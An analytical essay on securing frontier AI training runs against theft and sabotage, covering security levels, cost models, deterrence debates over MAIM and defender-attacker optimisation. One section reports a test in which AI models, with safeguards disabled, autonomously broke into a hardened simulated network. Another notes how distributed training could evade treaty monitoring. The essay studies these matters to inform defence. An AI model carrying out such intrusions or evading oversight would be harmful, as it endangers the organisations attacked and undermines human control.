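Suppose a developer has $40 million for protection. Each site has $4 million in fixed costs, and only the money left over makes attacks harder. Every site runs a readable copy of the model. The attacker has $10 million and spreads it evenly across the sites, which is its best choice for every outcome in the table. The probabilities come from the simple contest formula.

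| | One site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Protection at each site after fixed costs | $36 million | $6 million |
| Chance that a thief gets the model | 22% | 75% |
| Average share of chips destroyed | 22% | 29% |
| Chance of losing all the chips | 22% | 0.7% |

Using four sites greatly reduces the risk of total destruction but makes theft much more likely. Lowering the risk of theft to 22% would cost the developer about $174 million, more than four times its budget.

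Concentration also has a drawback, because a single site is a more valuable target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes frontier training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value that attracts capable states and insiders. If the attacker spent $30 million on the single site instead of $10 million, the chance of theft there would rise to 45%, which is still well below 75%.

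The developer can get much of the benefit of both by keeping the readable weights at one strongly protected site and dispersing the encrypted checkpoints and spare chips. But if the run has to move after an attack, the weights become readable at another site. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the outset, and that some are impossible to add later. The developer therefore needs to have a spare site protected before an attack, or it will have to choose between a longer delay and a higher risk of theft. This favours borrowing chips from the developer's own experiments, which its own security probably already protects, before renting from an outside provider.

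### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for this kind of protection comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed about thirty security and AI experts on how to prevent the theft of model weights. The scale has five security levels, defined by which attackers each level should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Independent security layers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | none specified | multifactor login, software updates |
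| SL2 | professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | none specified | guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | central storage of weights, restricted ways to use them |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state agencies | 4 | hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | complete isolation from outside networks |

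Independence matters as much for layers of protection as it does for backups. If each layer lets through half of the attacks that reach it, two layers let through 25%, four let through 6% and eight let through 0.4%. But if one attacker in twenty is an insider who can pass every layer, those totals rise to 29%, 11% and 5%. After four layers, vetting staff and requiring two people for sensitive actions may help more than adding another barrier of the same kind.

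RAND gives no price for each level, but finds that cost and effort rise significantly from one to the next. Much of the burden is lost convenience. Some of the experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

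In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues try to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the simple contest formula, limiting this attacker to a 20% chance of success would require spending $4 billion on protection. By comparison, a 90-day run on 25,000 chips costs about $586 million at the rent used earlier. The rule for a single site facing a strong attacker was to move money into recovery, but that doesn't work for theft.

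A safeguard can work if the attacker can't simply outspend it. The draft requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the limit were 1 megabit a second, copying them out would take 185 days, even for an intruder who controlled every computer inside. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

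The limit would be hard to combine with training at several sites. The trillion-parameter example needed a link of about 33 gigabits a second, which could carry all the weights out in eight minutes. Thiergart and colleagues confine each area holding weights to one facility and require encrypted drives for larger transfers. They accept that this may make distributed training infeasible. As a speculative option, they suggest sites could exchange updates once a day by carrying drives between them. With 20-second steps, that is one exchange every 4,320 steps. The run across three supercomputers exchanged results more often, every 1,000 steps, and still produced a noticeably worse model.

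Backups are less affected. If a courier leaves once a day with an encrypted checkpoint and takes a day to arrive, the newest copy at the distant site is between one and two days old. Losing the main site then means losing up to two days of training, instead of half an hour with a fast link. A developer worried about theft by a state could reasonably accept that loss.

SL5's rules on keys also conflict with recovery. RAND's benchmark forbids any alternative way of retrieving a key, which removes a route for thieves but means a lost key can't be recovered. The two-of-three arrangement described earlier had a 0.12% chance of losing the key, and the developer would have no fallback if that happened. RAND also ranks security far above availability at this level, so engineers couldn't connect outside equipment to fix an urgent fault, and restarts would take longer even without an attack.

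More recent work suggests that SL5 is easier to achieve for running finished models than for training them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can already build SL5 sites for running trained models with proven technology, if they accept fixed software, few connections and restricted access. Fixed software would severely restrict a training team that changes its code to keep a run going.

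Developers also have too little reason to pay for this protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each layer costs much more than the last, while many of the benefits go to the public. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and its country another $8 billion, and a new layer would lower the chance of theft by two percentage points. The layer is worth $40 million to the developer and $200 million in total. If it costs $100 million, the developer won't buy it without a subsidy or a legal requirement. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends federal standards for cyber and physical security, and more data centres for redundancy.

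### Burial and air defence

None of the five security levels would protect a data centre from a missile. Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. They reject building one underground because, they say, construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers would still be a threat.

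They cite no source for the cost, but a rough calculation can test it. TechRepublic's *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits* gives construction costs from the consultancy Turner & Townsend, the highest being $15.2 per watt in Tokyo. At that price, a one-gigawatt site costs about $15 billion to build. If its chips and networking cost another $35 billion, the total is about $50 billion.

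| Size | Above ground | Buried, if construction costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | $50 billion | $96 billion |
| 5 gigawatts | $251 billion | $479 billion |

For a one-gigawatt project to cost even $300 billion, underground construction would have to cost 17 times as much as building in Tokyo. The claim is believable for a five-gigawatt project, but that would also cost a few hundred billion dollars above ground. The sum is also less prohibitive than it sounds. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* mentions projections that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will pass $1 trillion by 2027.

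Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about time is stronger. If an ordinary site takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. The developer would have to settle the size and cooling of the halls long before it knew which chips would go in them, and they add that a tenfold expansion later would be prohibitively difficult. They are also right that burial leaves other routes of attack open. If four independent threats each have a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%, and removing one threat lowers it to 27%. But their case for deterrence depends on data centres staying vulnerable, and they want states to agree not to fortify them, so they aren't neutral judges of how much money and time burial would take.

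Burial makes much more sense for the small systems that recovery depends on. The 90 daily checkpoints in the earlier example would fit in a single rack, and the keys and a copy of the identity system would fit beside it. A developer could bury all of this, along with a shelter for the staff, in months.

Air defence has an even larger fixed cost. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2022 that a new Patriot battery costs about $1.1 billion with its missiles. That is nearly twice the cost of the compute for the 90-day run, and four distant sites would need four batteries. Private companies don't generally operate such weapons, so in practice a developer chooses whether to build in an area a government already defends.

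Ukraine has combined shelters, spare parts and scattered generation since Russia began its campaign against the power grid in October 2022. Crews surrounded transformers with sandbags and stone-filled baskets to stop fragments, and later with concrete structures to stop drones. Transformers suit this protection because they are compact and can take years to replace. Large power stations are too big to enclose, and Ukraine lost much of its generating capacity to strikes in the spring of 2024. That September, the International Energy Agency recommended better physical protection, faster delivery of spare parts and more small generators across the country. Ukraine keeps many details of the damage secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which measure prevented the most outages for the money. For a data centre, Ukraine's experience mainly supports enclosing the transformer, or storing a spare,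 before trying to reinforce the data halls.

### The December 2026 cyber test

Physical barriers don't stop an intruder who arrives through the network, and this kind of attack has become much easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

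The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours.

The test conditions favoured the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions. A configuration error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended, and the network was small, with no real users. The result shows what hardening achieves without active defenders, but it is weak evidence about a network with a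 good security team.

Even so, this attack is a warning about the contest formula. If building the network cost $1 million, the formula would give a $168 attack about one chance in 6,000. Money spent on attacking this network achieved far more per dollar than money spent on protecting it. An attacker can also afford many attempts at that price. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would probably fail at least once in 300, and 300 attempts would cost about $50,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the defender learns nothing from failed ones. Neither assumption holds if a security team investigates every alarm, so such a team is a better purchase than another passive barrier.

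Speed matters for the same reason. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that doesn't read overnight alarms until morning could be too late.

The most secure targets may still withstand attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges rated Elite, but it solved 39% of those rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Capabilities are rising quickly, so a developer planning a site that opens in two years shouldn't count on the Elite challenges remaining unsolved.

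The models in Zero Energy sought administrative control of the research network, which depends on its identity system. A developer's recovery plan depends on the same kind of system. The emergency accounts, keys and backup controls should therefore work without the main network's logins, so that an intruder who takes over the network can't also prevent its repair.

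## Allowing for a rival state's response

A state that can attack a training run must still decide whether an attack is worthwhile, and the defender's preparations affect that decision. They may deter the state, but they may also lead it to plan a larger attack or to suspect that the defender is about to race ahead.

### The attacker's decision

In its simplest form, an attack makes sense to the attacker when

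chance of success × delay × value of each month of delay > cost of the attack + expected retaliation

Suppose each month of delay is worth $10 billion to the attacker, the attack costs $1 billion, and there is a 20% chance of retaliation that would cost the attacker $200 billion. The attacker's expected cost is then $41 billion. An attack with a 50% chance of causing a 12-month delay has an expected value of $60 billion, so the attacker goes ahead. Protection that lowers the chance of success to 30% would deter the attack by reducing that value to $36 billion. Faster recovery that shortens the delay to seven months instead would also deter it, by reducing the value to $35 billion.

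With these invented figures, the attacker gives up once the average delay (the chance of success multiplied by the delay if it succeeds) falls below 4.1 months. The defender in the single-site model minimised the same kind of product, so spending that limits the average loss also reduces the attacker's gain.

But a month of delay may not always be worth the same to a rival. A rival that is six months behind and wants to take the lead gains little from a two-month delay and a great deal from a seven-month one. Cutting the delay from twelve months to seven does almost nothing to deter that rival, while cutting it from seven to five removes most of its motive to cause the delay.

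*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines deterrence as attaching penalties to an action to make it less attractive. Deterrence changes the right-hand side of the inequality, where a developer can do little because only governments can credibly threaten another state. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The government would keep its detailed internal policy largely classified and issue a short public statement that is deliberately less specific.

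Such threats depend on the victim finding out who was responsible. If the attacker in the example could hide well enough to cut the chance of retaliation to 5%, an average delay of just over a month would make the attack worthwhile. A developer can help identify an attacker by keeping system logs where an intruder can't erase them.

The ability to recover also deters only an attacker who knows about it. A developer could publish the result of a restore drill without revealing where it keeps its spare chips.

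### Fast recovery and larger attacks

An attacker who sees that a limited attack would achieve little can give up or plan a bigger one. Suppose the limited attack has an expected cost of $41 billion, as before. Suppose also that a larger attack, which reaches the defender's spare capacity as well, costs $5 billion to carry out and has a 40% chance of provoking the same retaliation. Its expected cost is then $85 billion.

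| Defender's recovery | Limited attack: average delay and attacker's gain | Larger attack: average delay and attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 months, gains $19 billion | 10 months, gains $15 billion |
| Fast after limited attacks only | 2 months, loses $21 billion | 9 months, gains $5 billion |
| Fast after limited attacks, faster after larger ones | 2 months, loses $21 billion | 8 months, loses $5 billion |

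The attacker chooses the limited attack against a slow defender because it gains more from that attack than from the larger one. If the defender recovers faster from small losses, the limited attack is no longer worthwhile, but the larger one still is. The attacker gives up both attacks only in the last row. A developer that improves its recovery should therefore plan for losing its spares along with its main site.

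The attacker could also repeat the limited attack. If the 20% chance of retaliation covers a whole campaign, three attacks gain $17 billion, although one alone loses $21 billion. If the defender's government instead treats each attack as a separate offence, the campaign loses $63 billion. Attacks may also become harder to repeat. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether repeated sabotage would remain viable as attackers use up their methods and defenders strengthen their systems.

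### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply similar reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's project, by means that could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, rather than let the rival gain sole control of such a system. Because AI projects are easier to disable than to defend, every state would have reason to hold back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

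In the inequality, MAIM assumes a high chance of success and an enormous value for each month of delay, because the attacker fears for its survival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why that fear could outweigh the threat of retaliation. It first gives the value that a nuclear first strike must exceed to be worthwhile:

threshold = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. If I is $1 billion and D is $200 billion, the threshold is $202 billion when π is 50% and $805 billion when π is 20%. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore discourage one. The paper argues that a race to build AI as capable as humans has no such safeguard, because the winner would dominate and the loser couldn't strike back. A state that expects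 to lose may then think waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states will behave this way. AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which advance should trigger sabotage, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. The threat of sabotage may not be credible, since even a cyberattack could bring severe retaliation. Sabotage may also fail, because a developer can rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it over several sites. They also question whether the first state to build superintelligence would dominate if its rivals were only months behind or could steal the model.

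Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems carry out research without human help, a stage they call an *intelligence recursion* and propose as the red line. They also say that comparisons with nuclear retaliation are misplaced, because MAIM relies on sabotage before a rival succeeds and works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That answers the objection only for the state being sabotaged, because anonymity also lowers the retaliation a saboteur expects and so makes an attack more attractive, including one on a harmless project.

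RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival destroy it. If sabotage has a 70% chance of ending the project, a state that continues has a 30% chance of finishing, while one that stops has none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would make that state spend money on hardening instead of research and could steer it away from the riskiest methods.

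### Seeing what a rival is doing

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, concentrates on whether states could see enough to know when to act, and finds four obstacles:

- Chips and data centres are incomplete measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.
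- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Research takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, especially if the spies also steal methods.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes a similar comparison with the Soviet Union's covert nuclear test in Kazakhstan. British and American aircraft detected that test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but a new training method leaves no airborne trace.

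A state that misses a real bid for dominance may lose its independence, while one that reacts to a false alarm may start a war. Suppose one in 50 suspicious projects is a real bid, and a spy agency flags 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. Only 16% of the flagged projects would be real bids, so a state that attacked every flagged project would attack about five harmless ones for each real bid.

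Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also want states to agree on inspections and other forms of verification. They argue that a threat can work without a precise red line, as threats to respond to a cyberattack on the American power grid seem to have done. Verification would help most with the problem Arnold raises, but Arnold points out that some of the tools Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are counting on don't exist yet.

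A rival state that cannot see clearly what a developer is doing may mistake defences against attack for preparations to race. For example, it may be unable to tell a spare training site from the first stage of a secret project.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later reviewed the debate and estimated a chance of about 25% that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate uses China as the attacker and the United States as the leader, though the argument applies to any pair of rivals. It is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then take effective action, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

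The three numbers are personal judgements, but they show where resilience matters. If American developers could keep training despite attacks, the United States would have less reason to back down. Lowering the last figure to 40% to reflect this reduces the total to 17%. China would presumably also be less willing to act.

### How long destroyed compute would delay a country

A quantitative model published in 2026 tries to replace guesses about sabotage with estimates of delay. It covers the United States and China and works in four steps:

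1. It sets the amount of *effective compute* needed to train a system of a given ability. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, so software that halves the computation needed counts the same as twice as many chips.
2. It forecasts each country's compute from data on existing clusters and a forecast of global growth. China starts with about 14% of the world total, which falls to 9% by the time of the attack.
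3. It estimates software progress, which is faster when researchers have more compute for experiments.
4. It removes part of a country's compute and measures how much later the country reaches the required level.

The model varies the share of compute destroyed, whether the country can still get new chips, whether the attacks continue, and whether the government concentrates the surviving compute in one project. The attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years but don't prevent it permanently. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. Even these delays would require a huge attack on a nuclear-armed country, so the author concludes that relying on such attacks to prevent superintelligence indefinitely would be very risky.

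A one-off loss of existing chips has little effect in the model, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. For example, if a country's compute triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it, the country regains its old total in seven months, as long as construction continues on schedule. It reaches nine times that total only a month later than it would have without the attack.

#### Construction and funding

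The model assumes that the country keeps building as planned, whatever the cost. Plans often slip even in peacetime. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) reports that up to half of them are running late. These ordinary delays would slow construction with or without an attack. If construction ran at half the planned rate in both cases, the attack would still add only about a month in the simple calculation.

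If the attack itself halved the rate of construction, the added delay would be eight months. Private investors and insurers would probably back away from sites that might be attacked, and the model's results describe a case in which a government makes up all the missing money. How quickly a government would do so is probably the most important uncertainty in the model. A country that wants to be able to recover could decide in advance who would pay for rebuilding.

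#### Software progress

Better software can also make up for lost chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Without any rebuilding, software would make up for a 90% loss in about two years at the slow end of that range and about seven months at the fast end.

Both figures assume that software progress continues at the same speed after the attack. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists reasons to doubt this. Better algorithms may need larger training runs to show their value, more research labour may need more compute for experiments, and much of what is counted as algorithmic progress may come from better data. The model already makes software progress depend on compute, which is better than assuming a fixed rate. If the dependence is stronger than in the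 model, the delays would be longer.

#### Concentrating what survives

In one version of the model, the government gives the leading company 90% of the country's surviving compute and of any built later, all for research and development. This removes much of the delay. In the milder scenarios, the company can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

For example, say the leading company has 20% of the country's compute and an attack destroys 70% of the country's total. If the company then had nine tenths of the remaining 30%, it would have 27% of the original total, about a third more than before. It would have less compute than before only if the attack destroyed more than about 78% of the total.

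The calculation treats all chips as interchangeable, but they would be of several types and spread across many buildings. Other companies' customers would also lose service. Concentration is like borrowing chips from a developer's own experiments, but on a national scale. It needs similar preparation: legal powers, software that runs on different chips, and a way to train across distant sites. A developer that isn't the national leader should also consider that the government might take its spare compute after an attack.

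A company can't infer how long its own run would stop from a delay measured in years for a whole country. Such a delay is also long compared with the leads that states have. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a one-year delay to the United States could put China ahead if China's own work continued. A temporary delay can therefore be enough to make an attack tempting, although the victim would probably strike back at the attacker's compute.

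### Resilience and the stability of a race

Arnold describes how fear alone could start a conflict. Each state thinks the other may attack if it believes its rival is close to superintelligence, so each considers attacking first. Resilience weakens this incentive, because neither state gains much by striking first if both can recover in a month. A state with good backups can also wait for better information after an alarming report, because it would lose less if waiting proved to be a mistake.

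The opposing argument is that vulnerability restrains a state that wants to race ahead. Barnett and Scher think mutual sabotage can be stable only if states can see one another's projects and disrupt them before any state can secretly advance beyond the level the others will tolerate. Hidden sites make projects harder to see, and fast recovery makes disruption less effective. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy hardening as a drastic escalation and proof of hostile intent.

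Resilience could also weaken agreements between states to limit AI training. Barnett considers a treaty that would ban training runs above a certain size and gather AI chips in monitored data centres. Training methods that tolerate slow links and missing sites, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, could help a developer evade the ban by training across many small, unmonitored clusters. Barnett expects such advances to be difficult to reverse. But algorithmic progress also threatens the treaty, so keeping developers vulnerable wouldn't preserve it for long.

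The two views lead to opposite advice on security. According to Delaney, people who prefer mutual vulnerability might want developers to stop short of SL5, RAND's highest security level, so that rivals can still see and disrupt their projects. People who prefer that the United States race ahead might want hardened sites, distributed training and a commitment to severe retaliation. Barnett and Scher note that mutual sabotage needs security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but lets in rival states. Such security would be hard to achieve, and may be impossible now that AI models have broken into AISI's hardened test network so cheaply.

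In the earlier example, the attacker gained $19 billion from attacking a slow defender and nothing from attacking a well-prepared one. A rival that expects the defender to be well prepared in a year therefore has a reason to attack before then. Burying a data centre gives a rival years to react, while copying checkpoints to another continent gives it almost no time.

Encrypted backups and spare chips at declared sites also alarm a rival less than secret or buried ones. They limit the damage from an attack, but a rival can still see where the chips are, and inspectors can visit. A developer can therefore adopt them without settling the argument over MAIM. Hidden sites and training across many small clusters affect other states' ability to monitor AI, so a government should take part in the decision to use them.

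## Comparing complete defence plans with numbers

A developer usually has to choose between whole plans, and a plan that works well against one kind of attack may work badly against another. The following comparison uses an invented 100-day run on one site. Without new defences, the developer expects:

- six outages of one day each
- a 4% chance of losing the site, which would delay the run by 150 days
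- a 5% chance of silent corruption, which would cost 50 days
- a 2% chance that someone steals the model, which the developer considers as bad as a 300-day delay

Assume three plans cost the same. Plan A is protection, which halves the number of outages and every probability. Plan B is recovery on the same site, which shortens each outage to 0.1 day and cuts the time lost to corruption to 20 days. Plan C adds dispersal to B by splitting the run across four sites. Each site has its own 4% chance of loss and 2% chance of theft, but losing one sets the run back only 15 days, as in the earlier four-site run.

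The delays include lost work, restart time and missing capacity, as in the delay formula. Multiplying each delay by its probability gives the average loss in days.

| | No new defences | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | 6 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Loss of a site | 4% × 150 = 6 | 2% × 150 = 3 | 4% × 150 = 6 | 4 × 4% × 15 = 2.4 |
| Corruption | 5% × 50 = 2.5 | 2.5% × 50 = 1.25 | 5% × 20 = 1 | 5% × 20 = 1 |
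| **All disruption** | **14.5** | **7.25** | **7.6** | **4.0** |
| Theft | 2% × 300 = 6 | 1% × 300 = 3 | 2% × 300 = 6 | 7.8% × 300 = 23.3 |
| **Total with theft** | **20.5** | **10.25** | **13.6** | **27.3** |

The 7.8% is the chance that a thief succeeds at at least one of the four sites (1 − 0.98⁴). The table counts theft only once because a second theft would add little harm, but every lost site adds to the delay.

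Plan C is clearly the best against disruption. With theft included, it is worse than buying no defences at all.

### How much a theft is worth

The 300 days are a judgement, and a different value could change the ranking. If a theft is as bad as V days of delay, plan C loses 4.0 + 0.0776V days on average and plan A loses 7.25 + 0.01V, so C is better than A only if V is below about 48 days. Plan A beats plan B at any value of V because its disruption loss and its chance of theft are both smaller.

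One way to estimate V is by how far behind the thief is. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, put one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. If V is 120 days, the totals are 8.5 days for A, 10 for B and 13.3 for C. If V is 240 days, they are 9.7, 12.4 and 22.6.

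A thief only six weeks behind would gain less, so a developer worried only about such close rivals could reasonably prefer C. But a model still in training may be well ahead of any released model, and so more valuable to steal than these comparisons suggest.

### Assumptions that change the ranking

Plan C's advantage depends on the sites failing separately. If a single event with a 4% chance of happening could destroy all four sites, it would stop the run for 150 days, just as it would with a single site. C's disruption loss would rise to 0.6 + 6 + 1 = 7.6 days, equal to B's and slightly higher than A's. If shared events accounted for half of each site's risk, the loss would be 5.8 days, and C would beat A only if a theft counted as a loss of less than about 21 days.

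Training across four sites may also be slower. Every 1% of extra training time adds a day to the run whether or not anyone attacks, so an overhead of 3.25% would cancel C's lead over A on disruption.

Plan A relies on guards and access controls to prevent half of the six outages. If ordinary faults cause all six, that won't happen, and A's disruption loss rises from 7.25 days to 10.25. Fast restarts are worth buying for ordinary faults alone, so the developer should have them under every plan. Protection combined with fast restarts loses 4.85 days to disruption, or 7.85 days in total when theft is included, which is better than any of the three original plans. Plan C would beat this combination only if a theft were counted as a loss of less than 13 days.

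### When the attacker sees the plan

The table also assumes that attackers will choose the same attacks whatever defences the developer buys. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain why this can lead to bad decisions. In their example, an attacker has two options, with a 60% and a 30% chance of success. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

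With fixed probabilities, the attacker should choose the 60% option, so the defender should spend everything on defending against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether that option will work, it will switch to the other option 40% of the time. Preparing for both attacks saves 576,000 lives on average, while preparing only for the more likely one saves 540,000. Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of probabilities and choosing the plan whose highest average loss is smallest.

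To apply the same test to the three plans, ignoring theft, suppose saboteurs succeed as often as before but can put all their effort into either destroying sites or corrupting the model. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.045 under plan A, 0.09 under B and 0.21 under C, which has four sites to attack. The next table gives the average disruption loss in days, including outages.

| Plan | Attackers only destroy sites | Attackers only corrupt the model | Worse of the two |
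|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.75 | 5.25 | 9.75 |
| B | 14.1 | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| C | 3.75 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Plan B's loss nearly doubles from 7.6 days because attackers stop using the attacks it handles well. Plan C's loss rises only from 4.0 to 4.8 days.

### Solving larger cases

The best choice is easy to see with three plans and two attacks. A real developer might have dozens of possible purchases, with too many combinations to list. For example, there are more than eight billion ways to choose eight items from 69.

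*Defender–attacker–defender optimisation* searches these combinations systematically. The defender first spends a budget, the attacker sees the result and chooses the most harmful attack within its resources, and the defender then makes the best use of whatever still works. In the three-plan example, the last stage is implicit in figures such as the 15-day delay, which is the delay if the developer continues training on the other sites.

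A common way to solve such a problem alternates between choosing a defence and looking for the worst attack on it. Applied to the table above, it takes two rounds:

1. Start with corruption as the only known attack. Plan B is best, with a loss of 2.4 days. More kinds of attack can only make things worse, so the final answer must be at least 2.4.
2. Find the worst attack on plan B. This is destruction, with a loss of 14.1 days, so the final answer can't be higher than 14.1.
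3. Add destruction to the known attacks and choose again. Plan C is now best, with a loss of 4.8 days, which raises the lower limit to 4.8.
4. The worst attack on plan C also costs 4.8 days. The two limits meet, so C is the best plan against disruption.

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) used a model of this kind to test the natural rule of protecting everything that the worst attack on the undefended system would hit, then spending the rest of the budget as well as possible. On a standard test model of a power grid, this rule led to losses almost 28% higher than the best plan did. The best plan protected only half of the lines that the worst attack would hit, because the attacker would switch to other targets anyway.

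The same group later applied the method to the seven bridges of eighteenth-century Königsberg in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011). They calculated that losing two bridges at random would add 18.9 minutes to an average journey of 37.6 minutes, while losing the two that mattered most would add 44.5 minutes. The best bridge to protect with money for only one was not among the best two to protect with money for two. A planner who ranked the bridges by importance and protected them in that order until the money ran out would therefore have made the wrong choice for at least one budget.

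Alderson and colleagues also compared two ways to improve the network. With one bridge protected and two lost, the average journey took 75.9 minutes. Upgrading two roads shortened it to 68.5 minutes, while adding a new bridge shortened it to 53.5. They assumed the new bridge was indestructible, which favours redundancy more than a real spare site would.

Standard versions similarly assume that a protected part can't fail and that an attack on an unprotected part always works. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (Affar and Medal, 2024) instead lets spending by each side change the probability of damage. This fits plan A better because the plan's protection only halves the risks.

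### The hospital-network study

The hospital model described earlier works this way. Helfrich and Grass applied it to 62 hospitals in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The defender's budget covered about a fifth of the available IT controls, backup capacity and cooperation agreements. The attacker's budget covered about 5% of the possible attack steps, some of which the controls made more expensive. The hospitals then rescheduled treatment over four months, with the affected systems down for the first 14 days.

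The calculation took five days. The best plan spent 72% of the budget on cooperation agreements, 27% on backup capacity and 1% on controls. The worst attack on this plan reduced capacity by up to 20% a day, and the backlog took 76 days to clear. The hospitals used their backup capacity in the first two weeks and one another's capacity for about two months. An AI developer could similarly restart quickly with a small idle reserve and make up the rest of the work with borrowed chips.

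Helfrich and Grass compared combinations of measures on a smaller network of four hospitals.

| Measures | Total loss compared with no preparation | Days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 102 |
| Cooperation | 93% | 81 |
| Controls | 86% | 102 |
| Backup capacity | 39% | 81 |
| Cooperation and controls | 54% | 81 |
| Backup capacity and controls | 38% | 81 |
| Cooperation and backup capacity | 37% | 54 |
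| All three | 15% | 46 |

The measures work better together. If each measure cut the remaining loss by the same percentage with or without the others, all three together would leave 32% of the loss, about twice the 15% in the table. Cooperation would look almost worthless if the measures were tested one at a time. The comparison doesn't include the cost of each combination, so it can't show which is the best value.

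Controls received only 1% of the budget in the large network, but in the small network, adding them to the other two measures cut the loss from 37% to 15%. The networks differ, so controls may not have been as useful in the large one, but this result is still a reason not to judge a measure by its share of the budget.

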